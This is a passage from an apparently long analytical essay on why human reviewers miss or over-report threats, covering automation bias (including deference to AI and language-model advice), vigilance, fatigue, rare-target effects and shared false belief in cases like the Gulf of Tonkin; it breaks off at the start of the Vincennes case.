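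A student who followed every instruction from the aid and checked nothing else would have been right on 88 of the 100 events. The students with the aid averaged 88.7, so access to perfect gauges left them barely better off than if they had always followed the aid. They did catch some of the aid's failures, but they also made some mistakes of their own.

### The false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots rather than students, who have little to lose from a mistake in a laboratory. The pilots normally flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the traditional dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. During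 flight preparation, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would reveal a real fire.

Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they wrote in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

By their own standard, the pilots should have looked for a second sign of fire and left the engine running when they found none. Shutting it down could still be defended as a lenient response criterion, since ignoring a real fire is worse than shutting down a healthy engine. But in another experiment that Aviation Today mentions, 75% of crews shut down an engine when their equipment sensed the problem automatically, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. Automation therefore seems to influence the decision, beyond the fear of a fire.

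Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that would have supported the false alert but had not been there.

It is unclear when the pilots wrongly came to believe that they had seen other signs of fire. They may have glanced at the other indicators, expected them to confirm the fire, and misread them. Or they may have acted on the warning alone and filled in the missing signs later, when they had to explain a decision that their own rules did not support. In the second case, the false memory could not have caused the shutdown. Pilots described their decisions only after making them, so their accounts can't show which explanation is right.

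Either way, a false memory can mislead whoever reads the report. In the earlier example of intrusion detection, the odds that an alert was real were 1 to 505. Suppose an analyst also remembers a strange login that never happened, of a kind 99 times as common in real attacks as in harmless activity. A supervisor who treats the login as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 99 and get about 1 to 5, although the true odds are still 1 to 505. Checking the stored login records would expose the mistake, but asking the analyst for reasons would not.

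### Trust, saved effort and shared responsibility

The students did not think the aid was especially reliable, so too much trust may not explain these errors. The aid notified them of 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but on average they estimated both figures at about 82%. They followed 65% of the wrong instructions even though they believed that nearly one in five of the aid's instructions was wrong.

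The students' opinions of the aid were still related to their errors. Those who believed that it made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the task, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Skitka writes that the students who rated the aid as most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlations in her table imply that the fewest errors came from students who thought it often failed. The students gave all of these answers after the session, so they may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had done.

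People may also accept the machine's output to save effort. Skitka and her colleagues thought that most people choose whatever takes the least mental effort, and a message is easier to read than four moving gauges. This would fit Manzey and colleagues' finding that many students skipped checking when most alarms were true. But the cockpit students who had the aid found the session as difficult as the other group did, reported trying as hard, and did no better at keeping the circle centered, so it is unclear whether the aid saved them effort.

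A third possibility is that people treat the machine as a teammate and leave part of the work to it. People try less hard in groups, a tendency called social loafing. Harkins and Szymanski (1989), whom Skitka cites, found that people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

Adding a second person may not help much if responsibility for watching spreads so easily. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. This is a weak test of a second reviewer, because the partner had to solve multiplication problems at the same time and only the "pilot" could press the buttons. However, colleagues in a control room often have other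 work to do too.

The evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might both check more and feel more accountable without one causing the other.

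### Looking without taking in

These explanations cover why people defer to a machine, but not what happens to the evidence that contradicts it. A person may never look at that evidence, or may understand it but give it too little weight. They may also look at the right display without taking in what it shows, much as a driver can look at a junction and fail to see a motorcycle.

There is evidence that people sometimes accept a machine's wrong advice even after looking at the case themselves. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerized diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. These clinicians had examined and understood the evidence, but decided that the machine was more likely to be right. The pilots' false memories, by contrast, could fit any of the three accounts.

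Requiring reviewers to open the raw data should help if they otherwise wouldn't look at it. It will help much less if they already expect the data to confirm the alert, and not at all if they read the data correctly but assume the software is more likely to be right.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) try to explain these failures together as problems of attention. Complacency, in this literature, means monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working. They argue that it overlaps with automation bias because in both cases the person gives too little attention to the information behind the machine's output. Other tasks compete for that attention, and each time somebody skips a check without harm, skipping the next one seems safer.

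Manzey and colleagues' chemical-plant experiments fit this account well. An additional task made students check much less while the detector was silent, even though the detector had not changed. The results from the cockpit students fit less well, because any attention they withdrew from the gauges did not improve their control of the joystick. Their attention may have lapsed instead of moving to something else.

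The account also implies that people should resume checking after they see the aid fail, and they do seem to. A failure changes their later behavior more than a run of correct advice does, but they have to notice it. A student who misses an event that the aid didn't announce, and never learns of it, has had what looks like another good experience of trusting the aid.

### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

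Radiology experiments later found similar errors among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard risk categories. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the category, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

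| Radiologists' experience | Usual share of correct ratings | Share correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, although even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a clinic. No patient's health depended on the answers, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would be much worse than those in clinical use. The ten correct suggestions also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but that reason soon stopped being valid.

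A smaller study covers the opposite failure, in which the software does not flag a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Their recorded eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures are also a poor guide to how often such misses would happen in practice.

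This is a very clear omission error. In both conditions, the images were on the screen and the readers examined them for the same purpose. The lack of a prompt seems to have made a suspicious area look less suspicious.

Results in ordinary screening are much better, because the AI is usually right. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two people or to AI-supported reading. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading work. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Some readers may well have made omission or commission errors, but the benefits outweighed any such errors. Skitka's students showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

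Using an aid for a long time might also affect how people work without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of cases in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. They might have come to depend on the prompts and searched less carefully. But Sánchez points out that the patients or the season could also explain a difference between two short periods.

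### Wrong advice from language models

A mark on an image draws a doctor's attention to one place, and the doctor can check it by looking there. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can recommend a complete diagnosis and give fluent reasons for it. Checking that recommendation may take as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch.

Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model at any time. The researchers left the model's suggestions unchanged for half the physicians and inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases for the other half. Physicians who received the erroneous advice reasoned less accurately. Their training did not fully protect them. It may have helped, but the trial could not test this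 because it included no untrained physicians.

Training in the specialty itself may matter more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested automation bias among radiology residents at two levels of training, using written breast-imaging cases and risk estimates from a language model. The odds of the biased response were about one-eleventh as high among the residents with more training (odds ratio 0.09). Because the study included only 20 residents, the true effect could be much smaller. The residents also read descriptions instead of viewing the images, so they lacked the evidence a radiologist would normally use to challenge the estimate.

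Wrong advice from AI can make people less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), an article on medical education, summarizes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made a correct decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the level people achieved without AI. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. The article also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often.

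Some of this deference is not specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount either way. People who can't easily judge advice may follow any source that seems competent. If so, "automation bias" is partly a misleading name for a more general habit. Machines can, however, give advice far more often than a human colleague could.

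Physicians can also make too little use of a language model. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use ordinary reference material, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access to it must have missed much of the correct advice it could have given, perhaps because they asked poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression. The trial did not test these explanations.

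Neither the physicians misled by wrong advice nor those who gained little from good advice could reliably tell when the model was right. Telling them to trust it less would have prevented some commission errors but also led them to reject more correct advice.

### How one reviewer can ignore one alert and obey another

Having dismissed thousands of false alerts should make a person hard to fool with another only if the new alert comes from the same detector, or from one the person thinks is equally bad. In the intrusion example, 0.2% of alerts were true, while 94% of the aid's instructions in Skitka's experiment were right. A nurse could work with both kinds of machine in one shift, and it would make sense to treat them differently.

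Suppose an alert has probability p of being true. Responding to a false alert does 10 units of harm, missing a real threat does 100, and checking the evidence does 1 but always reveals the truth. Responding without checking then does 10 × (1 − p) units of harm on average, and ignoring the alert does 100 × p. Checking is the best choice only if both of these averages are greater than 1.

| Cost of a check | Ignore the alert unchecked | Check the evidence | Act on the alert unchecked |
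|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | p below 1% | p from 1% to 90% | p above 90% |
| 5 units | p below 5% | p from 5% to 50% | p above 50% |

When the burden of checking is low, this person would ignore the intrusion alerts and obey the cockpit aid, with no change in personality or general trust in machines. If the burden rises, the person should skip checks in more cases, both when ignoring alerts and when obeying them. Heavy workload can therefore increase alarm fatigue and automation bias at the same time, since a busy person gives up more by stopping to check. At these values, a check is never worthwhile once its burden exceeds about 9 units.

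Real people depart from the calculation. Most don't know p, and the cockpit students underestimated it. Manzey and colleagues' students checked alarms even though the scoring rules favored ignoring them. Reading a gauge also takes almost no effort, so saving effort hardly justifies following a wrong instruction in a real cockpit. And weighing effort against the risk of error can't explain why a pilot would remember a sign that never appeared.

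The same machine can produce both problems if people's response to its alerts (compliance) is separate from their response to its silence (reliance). One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez cites an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays that found a sensitivity of 33%, specificity of 83% and precision of 12%. By Bayes' theorem, these figures imply that sepsis occurred in about 6.6% of stays.

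Staff who checked the model's alerts would have found that 88% were false, and if they had checked the patients without alerts, they would have found no sepsis in about 95% of them. Silence was usually right only because most patients did not have sepsis. A patient without an alert still had about a 5.4% chance of sepsis, hardly less than the 6.6% chance of an average patient. The test measured the model and not the staff, but a doctor who judged the model by how often each output was right would have learned to ignore the alerts and trust the silence, and both habits would have led to missed cases.

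Experience at work makes this worse because people learn about false alarms sooner than missed events. A nurse who answers a false alarm finds out within a minute that the patient is fine. When a detector misses something, no alarm prompts a check, and the nurse may learn of the mistake hours later or never. Daily work can therefore make nurses distrust alerts more without testing their assumption that silence means the patient is fine.

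The hardest case is the reviewer who accepts a wrong alert from a detector known to be unreliable. The laboratory evidence explains this case less well because it mostly concerns aids that were usually right. Such a reviewer may have no time to check, and then acting on the alert makes sense at the harms above whenever p exceeds about 9%. Or the reviewer may have another reason to believe this particular alert. If the detector raises the same alert on a day when an attack seems likely, its poor record on quiet days is no longer a good guide to p, and a person who had ignored it for months could reasonably start to believe it.

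## Tiredness, stress and rare threats: how the reviewer's judgment shifts

The same reviewer may report an alert at nine in the morning and dismiss an identical one at four the next morning. In signal detection theory, the reviewer may have lost discriminability (d′), which tends to produce both more misses and more false alarms, or shifted the response criterion, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In principle, a manager can correct the criterion with new instructions or incentives, but these can't restore lost discriminability.

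### Detection over a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in 1948 by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They too got worse after about half an hour, a decline now known as the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline by interrupting the observers with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing, but that urging them to pay attention had no effect.

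Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers lose discriminability (d′) or become stricter during a watch. In a 1970s review, Swets found that the criterion almost always became stricter, while d′ fell only sometimes, and then by about 20%. In the studies Parasuraman classified, d′ fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. But when See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995, they found a loss of discriminability in most of them, including many slower tasks.

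Some of that loss may not be real, because observers in these experiments make so few false alarms. Suppose an observer detects 84% of signals in the first half of a watch and 69% in the second, with no false alarms among 100 harmless events in either half. Researchers can't calculate d′ from a false-alarm rate of zero, so they replace both zeros with the same small number. The calculated d′ then falls by 0.5. But an observer with a constant d′ of 4 who only became less willing to report a signal would produce the same results. The expected number of false alarms would fall from 0.13 to 0.02, which is too small a change to detect in 100 events.

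Thomson and colleagues tested this explanation by asking people to spot words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in creatures without four legs, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only the targets with these similar words, people had become stricter but no worse at telling them apart. Klein and Feltmate think that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the earlier evidence, and they don't accept that the ability to tell targets from other words never declines. They also describe newer analyses that point to lapses, when the observer isn't paying attention.

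There is therefore good evidence for a stricter criterion, but reasonable evidence for lower discriminability only in fast tasks that depend on memory. Either change produces more misses. One explanation for the stricter criterion is that observers start by expecting too many signals and say "yes" less often as they learn how rare the signals are, as in the probability matching seen in studies of alarms.

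Most of these observers were watching for brief signals they couldn't look at again. Broadbent, one of the first to apply signal detection theory to the problem, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. An alert usually waits in a queue until someone reviews it, so Mackworth's results apply better to a guard watching live video than to an analyst reading logs.

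Breast screening is closer to an analyst's work because the image stays on the screen. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024) analyzed the decisions of 360 experts in England who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. They counted how many women's images each expert had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes.

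| Position since the last break | Women recalled for further tests | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As the experts worked through a batch, they became faster and recalled fewer healthy women, but the share of cancers they detected did not measurably change. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end of the batch can't explain the result.

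Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became stricter about whom to recall, and that they could do so without missing more cancers because they had been recalling women with minimal signs of cancer at the start of a session. In a similar study in Norway, false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, but detected cancers also fell by 0.2 per 1,000. That is 50 fewer false recalls for each cancer no longer detected, which is an improvement only if missing a cancer is less than 50 times as bad as a needless recall.

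Unlike Mackworth's observers, the English experts also chose when to take breaks and how long to spend on each image. There is little real-world evidence on less flexible jobs. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of people at work, including the Norwegian one. In a study of airport baggage screening, people who worked for up to 60 minutes, taking breaks whenever they wanted, detected as many simulated threats as people limited to 20 minutes. The common rule that screeners should stop after 20 or 30 minutes therefore rests mainly on laboratory experiments.

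### Lost sleep and night shifts

Sleep loss seems to reduce discriminability more clearly than time on task does. *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment*, a study of visual search during night work, found a substantial fall in d′, which was greater on the first night shift when the search was difficult. People starting a run of night shifts have often been awake all day and are working when their body clock favors sleep. Lower discriminability should make them miss more threats and report more harmless events, unless they also change their criterion.

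Narciso, Barela and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance*, tested 20 technicians who run overnight sleep studies. The technicians took a ten-minute reaction test before and after a 12-hour night shift. Their average reaction time rose by only 13%, but their lapses of attention rose by 425%. Lapses in this kind of test are usually responses slower than half a second. The technicians therefore performed almost normally most of the time but sometimes stopped attending, which is hard to see from the average alone.

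Lapses can look like a change in both discriminability and the criterion. The reviewer in the intrusion example recognized 90% of real attacks and wrongly reported 5% of harmless alerts. If that reviewer dismissed one alert in five through inattention, the two rates would fall to 72% and 4%, meaning many more misses and slightly fewer false reports. The calculated d′ would drop from 2.9 to 2.3 and the criterion would appear stricter, although the reviewer's judgment of the other alerts had not changed.

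The technicians' results don't isolate the effect of shift length, because time of day and hours awake changed along with it and there was no comparison group. A half-second delay matters less to someone working through a queue than to a driver. Feeling sleepy is also a poor guide to performance. In *Sleepiness among personnel in the Norwegian Air Ambulance Service*, crews reported more sleepiness on their first day of duty, but their reaction times did not worsen. The researchers note that the test may have woken the crews up.

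### Why people miss rare threats

Even a fully rested reviewer misses more threats when threats are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage images for targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports their main result, that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect depends on how common targets are among the items a person examines. For an alert reviewer, that is the share of alerts that are real threats (the alerts' precision), not the share of all events that are threats.

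The low-prevalence effect comes mainly from a shift in the criterion, meaning how much evidence people need before they call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. In the leading account of the effect, people both demand more evidence and give up searching sooner.

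The average of 1.8 is probably too high, though the direction of the shift is much more certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

According to signal detection theory, reviewers who want to make as few errors as possible should adopt a stricter criterion when threats become rarer. When half of the images contained a target, Wolfe's participants missed 7% of targets. If they also made false alarms on 7% of the images without one, their d′ was about 2.95. To minimize errors when targets fell to 1% of images, they should have raised the required likelihood ratio, β, from 1 to 99, and they would then have missed about 53% of targets. They actually missed 30%, so on these assumptions they moved their criterion in the right direction, but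 not far enough. The low-prevalence effect is dangerous because missing a bomb or a cancer is far worse than a needless search, so the criterion that makes the fewest errors is much too strict.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, looked for the same effect in malicious email. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person at that rate saw only about three attacks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how any individual would perform, but the overall result fits the research on visual search.

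Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", in which people become worse at catching the remaining attacks as a filter removes more of them. The filter can still be well worth having. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails are attacks, and a filter removes 95 of the attacks and nothing else. The share of attacks in the inbox falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If that drop raised people's miss rate from 7% to 30%, successful attacks would still fall from 7 to 1.5.

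A detector raises the prevalence of threats among the items a reviewer sees. In the intrusion example, attacks made up 0.002% of events but 0.2% of alerts. This gives the reviewer an advantage over someone searching all the raw traffic, but real threats are still far rarer than in most laboratory experiments. Caruso and colleagues found that most studies set their low prevalence rate between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%.

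The low-prevalence effect also affects professionals. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and the radiologists or airport security officers in their data. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, security professionals also missed rare fake identity documents. But many of these tests took place outside ordinary work, and a miss in them had no serious consequences. This is one reason to insert test threats among real cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that this method reduced the effect in laboratory experiments.

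### Why rarity can also produce false threats

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite shift in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In one experiment, 48 Harvard students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces belonged to a threatening person. The faces ranged from "not very threatening" to "very threatening", based on other people's ratings. For half of the students, the share of faces from the threatening half of that range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 faces. These students began to call faces threatening that they would earlier have judged harmless, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

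This widening of a category as its members become rarer is called prevalence-induced concept change. It loosens the criterion, so a reviewer would make more false reports. The researchers also found it with colored dots and with proposals for unethical research. With the dots, it persisted when the researchers told students that the targets would become rarer, and even when they paid the students to keep their standard constant. A supervisor probably couldn't prevent it just by telling reviewers to be consistent.

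Whether people become stricter or looser as targets become rarer seems to depend largely on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had 51 online participants decide whether dots were blue while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Each participant did the task twice, once with feedback on whether each answer was right and once without. They became stricter with feedback, calling fewer dots blue, and looser without it. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others hardly changed in either case.

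Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people pay attention to. Without it, people can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often than before, and may try to compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less. The order of the conditions also mattered. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just done the task with feedback stayed strict when the feedback stopped, and their category did not widen.

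Concept change is weaker in tasks that resemble professional work. Caruso and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets became stricter even without feedback, though much less than with it. They also describe experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells, in which both novices and experts became stricter with feedback but showed no reliable change without it. The clearest evidence for a widening category therefore comes from students and online volunteers who made quick judgments about ambiguous items. A face has no definite point at which it becomes threatening, whereas an intrusion alert is either a real attack or not. Reviewers may be more prone to this widening when the category is vague, as with "suspicious behavior".

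Feedback at work is also less complete than in these experiments. Like nurses with bedside monitors, security analysts probably hear about their false alarms more often than their misses, which should make them stricter. Someone who submits reports and never learns the outcome is more like Levari's students, and might become looser as real threats decline. These are predictions from the laboratory results, since neither Levari's nor Lyu's experiments tested one-sided feedback.

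### Stress, anger and reminders of an attack

People under stress or time pressure tend to concentrate on whatever seems most important and take in less of everything else. This attentional narrowing can help if the neglected information is irrelevant. But to a reviewer, the alert often seems most important, while the evidence against it is in a log or on another gauge. Deciding without that evidence lowers discriminability. A reviewer who concentrates on the alert is more likely to make a false report, and one who concentrates on another urgent task is more likely to miss a threat. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine without checking the other signs of fire may have narrowed their attention in this way, but Mosier and colleagues' results don't show whether stress contributed.

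Anger seems to affect the criterion. *Emotion Guided Threat Detection* (Baumann and DeSteno, 2010) reports five experiments in which people decided quickly whether someone in a picture was holding a gun or a harmless object. Participants first wrote essays meant to make them feel an emotion such as anger, sadness or happiness, according to an interview with Baumann in Northeastern University's *3Qs*. Angry participants were more likely to mistake a wallet or a camera for a gun, but no more likely to mistake a gun for something harmless. Lower discriminability alone would normally increase both kinds of error, so the results look more like a looser criterion. Other negative emotions did not have the same effect.

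Anger made people more inclined to see a gun, but reminders of a real attack had a different effect. Wormwood, Lynn and colleagues (2016) tested 81 people from Northeastern University and the surrounding Boston community two to four months after the Boston Marathon bombings. Participants who received a negative framing of the bombings became worse at telling guns from other objects, but no more inclined to respond as if they had seen a gun. The decline was largest among those most affected by the bombings. Stress therefore does not always make people more inclined to see threats.

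It is unclear how far either result applies to professionals. The participants judged pictures in a laboratory, where mistakes hurt nobody. Bill Lewinski directs the Force Science Institute, which studies police use of force. He told Force Science News, in an article carried by Police1, that the anger research seemed sound but that people should not apply it too broadly to police shootings. An analyst with ten minutes and a full set of logs should be less likely than a police officer to make this kind of split-second mistake.

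Baumann and DeSteno argue that angry people needed less evidence to see a gun because they expected to encounter one. That explanation may matter more to the analyst than the error itself, because anger is only one source of such an expectation. An analyst who has just heard that an attack is under way may be calm and still need less evidence to report the next alert, and so may every colleague who heard the same news.

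## Shared belief in an attack: how groups report threats that did not occur

People who have heard the same warning can easily make the same mistake, and each then finds that the others agree. This often starts with a warning that leads everyone to expect an attack. Someone notices an ambiguous cue, such as a mark on a radar screen or an odd smell, and mistakes it for the attack. That person takes cover, falls ill or opens fire, and others treat the reaction as further evidence of danger. A decision-maker then receives accounts of the same few cues through several channels, and the accounts seem to confirm one another.

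Each step can be reasonable on its own, because a credible warning is a reason to think an attack is more likely, and other people's alarm is often evidence of a real threat. People go wrong when they count the same evidence more than once.

### Five witnesses, or one witness five times

Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 999, and people are five times as likely to report an attack when there is one as when there isn't. By Bayes' theorem, each independent report multiplies the odds by five.

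| Independent reports | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25 to 999 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 125 to 999 | 11% |
| 4 | 625 to 999 | 38% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 999 | 76% |

If five people instead pass on one person's sighting, the odds stay at 5 to 999, a probability of 0.5%. A commander who mistakes them for five witnesses will overestimate the probability about 150-fold. Many real cases fall in between. For example, five reports that go back to two separate sightings justify a probability of 2.4%.

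Reports are independent, in the sense used here, if one person's report does not make another's more likely once we know whether an attack is under way. Reports from two lookouts who never speak to each other can still fail to be independent if the same warning has led both to expect boats.

If a warning loosens people's response criterion, it also makes each report less informative. The factor of five could describe an observer who reports 50% of real attacks and 10% of harmless events. If a warning leads the same observer to report 90% of real attacks and 45% of harmless events, the factor drops to two. Five independent reports would then raise the probability of an attack only to about 3%. The warning may justify higher starting odds, but the reports that follow it should carry less weight than reports made without a warning.

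Observers who notice nothing also provide evidence. If ten other observers of the original kind had an equally good view and reported no attack, each would multiply the odds of an attack by 50/90. With five independent reports of an attack and those ten reports of none, the probability of an attack would still be below 1%. But headquarters usually hears from the people who saw something, and may never learn how many others were looking.

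### Torpedoes in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer USS Maddox, which escaped with a single bullet hole. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the USS Turner Joy, reported another attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes in response, and Congress passed a resolution giving him broad authority to use military force in Vietnam. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, an internal history for the National Security Agency (NSA), Hanyok concluded that no second attack took place.

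The warning came from an American listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam, which reported that the North Vietnamese navy might be planning an operation against the destroyers that night and soon afterwards named three boats. But the intercepted message mentioned no target, and the Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations" can also mean a long journey. A navy station in the Philippines read the same message as an order to refuel a damaged boat. It sent out its version at a lower priority, about two hours after the shooting had stopped. Captain Herrick, who commanded the patrol, did not know that the warning was one station's interpretation. He told his superiors that he had information indicating an imminent torpedo boat attack.

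The destroyers then began to pick up radar contacts. Two days earlier, Herrick had reported that one of the Maddox's radars and one of the Turner Joy's were out of order. The first contacts never came within 27 miles. Another appeared 15 miles away, but pilots sent to the spot found nothing. At 9:34 p.m. a contact appeared 9,800 yards from the Maddox, approached at nearly 40 knots and seemed to turn sharply at 6,200 yards. Officers on the Maddox took this as a boat turning away after firing a torpedo. North Vietnamese boats were supposed to fire from less than 1,000 yards. The sonar operator had heard a spike of noise but did not report it as a torpedo.

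Both ships began to swerve at high speed, and over the next two hours they dodged more than two dozen supposed torpedoes. Herrick and his officers eventually worked out that whenever a destroyer turned, its rudder reflected the turbulence from its own propellers and made a sound like a torpedo on the sonar, so the crew were evading sounds that their own turns had produced. Meanwhile, the Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds at what seemed to be as many as 13 boats. Its sonar never detected a torpedo, and in this later phase the Maddox could not find a target on its radar.

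Herrick sent his doubts to headquarters within an hour. War History Online's *Deep Water, Dark Secrets* quotes a cable in which he blamed "freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonar men" and asked for a complete evaluation before any further action. He still thought the first contact had been a real ambush. Johnson had nevertheless approved the strikes by 2 p.m. Washington time. About half an hour later, the NSA issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese account of the battle. It described two planes shot down and two ships "sacrificed". According to Hanyok, the agency had combined two unrelated messages.

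Shortly before 5 p.m., Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the evidence and relied on five points:

| Evidence for the attack | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A searchlight lit up the Turner Joy | Disputed eyewitness report |
| Lights on the bridge of an enemy boat | Disputed eyewitness report |
| An enemy boat shot at two American aircraft | The NSA translation |
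| The enemy "sacrificed" two boats | The same NSA translation |
| Admiral Sharp had concluded that there was an attack | A judgment about the available evidence |

Two of the five points came from the same document. A third was a conclusion by Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, rather than another observation of the enemy. That leaves at most three sources, and the two eyewitness reports came from crews who had been told to expect torpedo boats.

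There was already evidence against an attack. At almost the moment Herrick ordered his ships to fire, Phu Bai reported that two torpedo boats, including the one it had named earlier, were about to go under tow. Hanyok also calculates that boats from the two possible bases would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, at least 40% above their top speed, to reach the first close contact in time. The NSA left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of its later summaries, so readers saw mostly reports that agreed with one another. Hanyok attributes the omissions to a desire to support the Navy's account, and he found no sign of a conspiracy to invent evidence.

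Some naval writers still believe in the second attack. An article in the magazine Proceedings (2010) cites a written statement by witnesses who saw lights they took to be fast boats. It also cites two pilots who saw gun flashes on the water. The flashes are weak evidence, because a destroyer was firing hundreds of rounds in the dark. The lights are harder to explain. But the pilots' carrier reported at the time that its pilots had seen only the two destroyers and their wakes, and no intercepted message shows anyone directing an attack. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply to Hanyok, called his argument on this point even more convincing than earlier ones.

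### The airliner that seemed to descend

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The plane had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas. Iran's air force also used that airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

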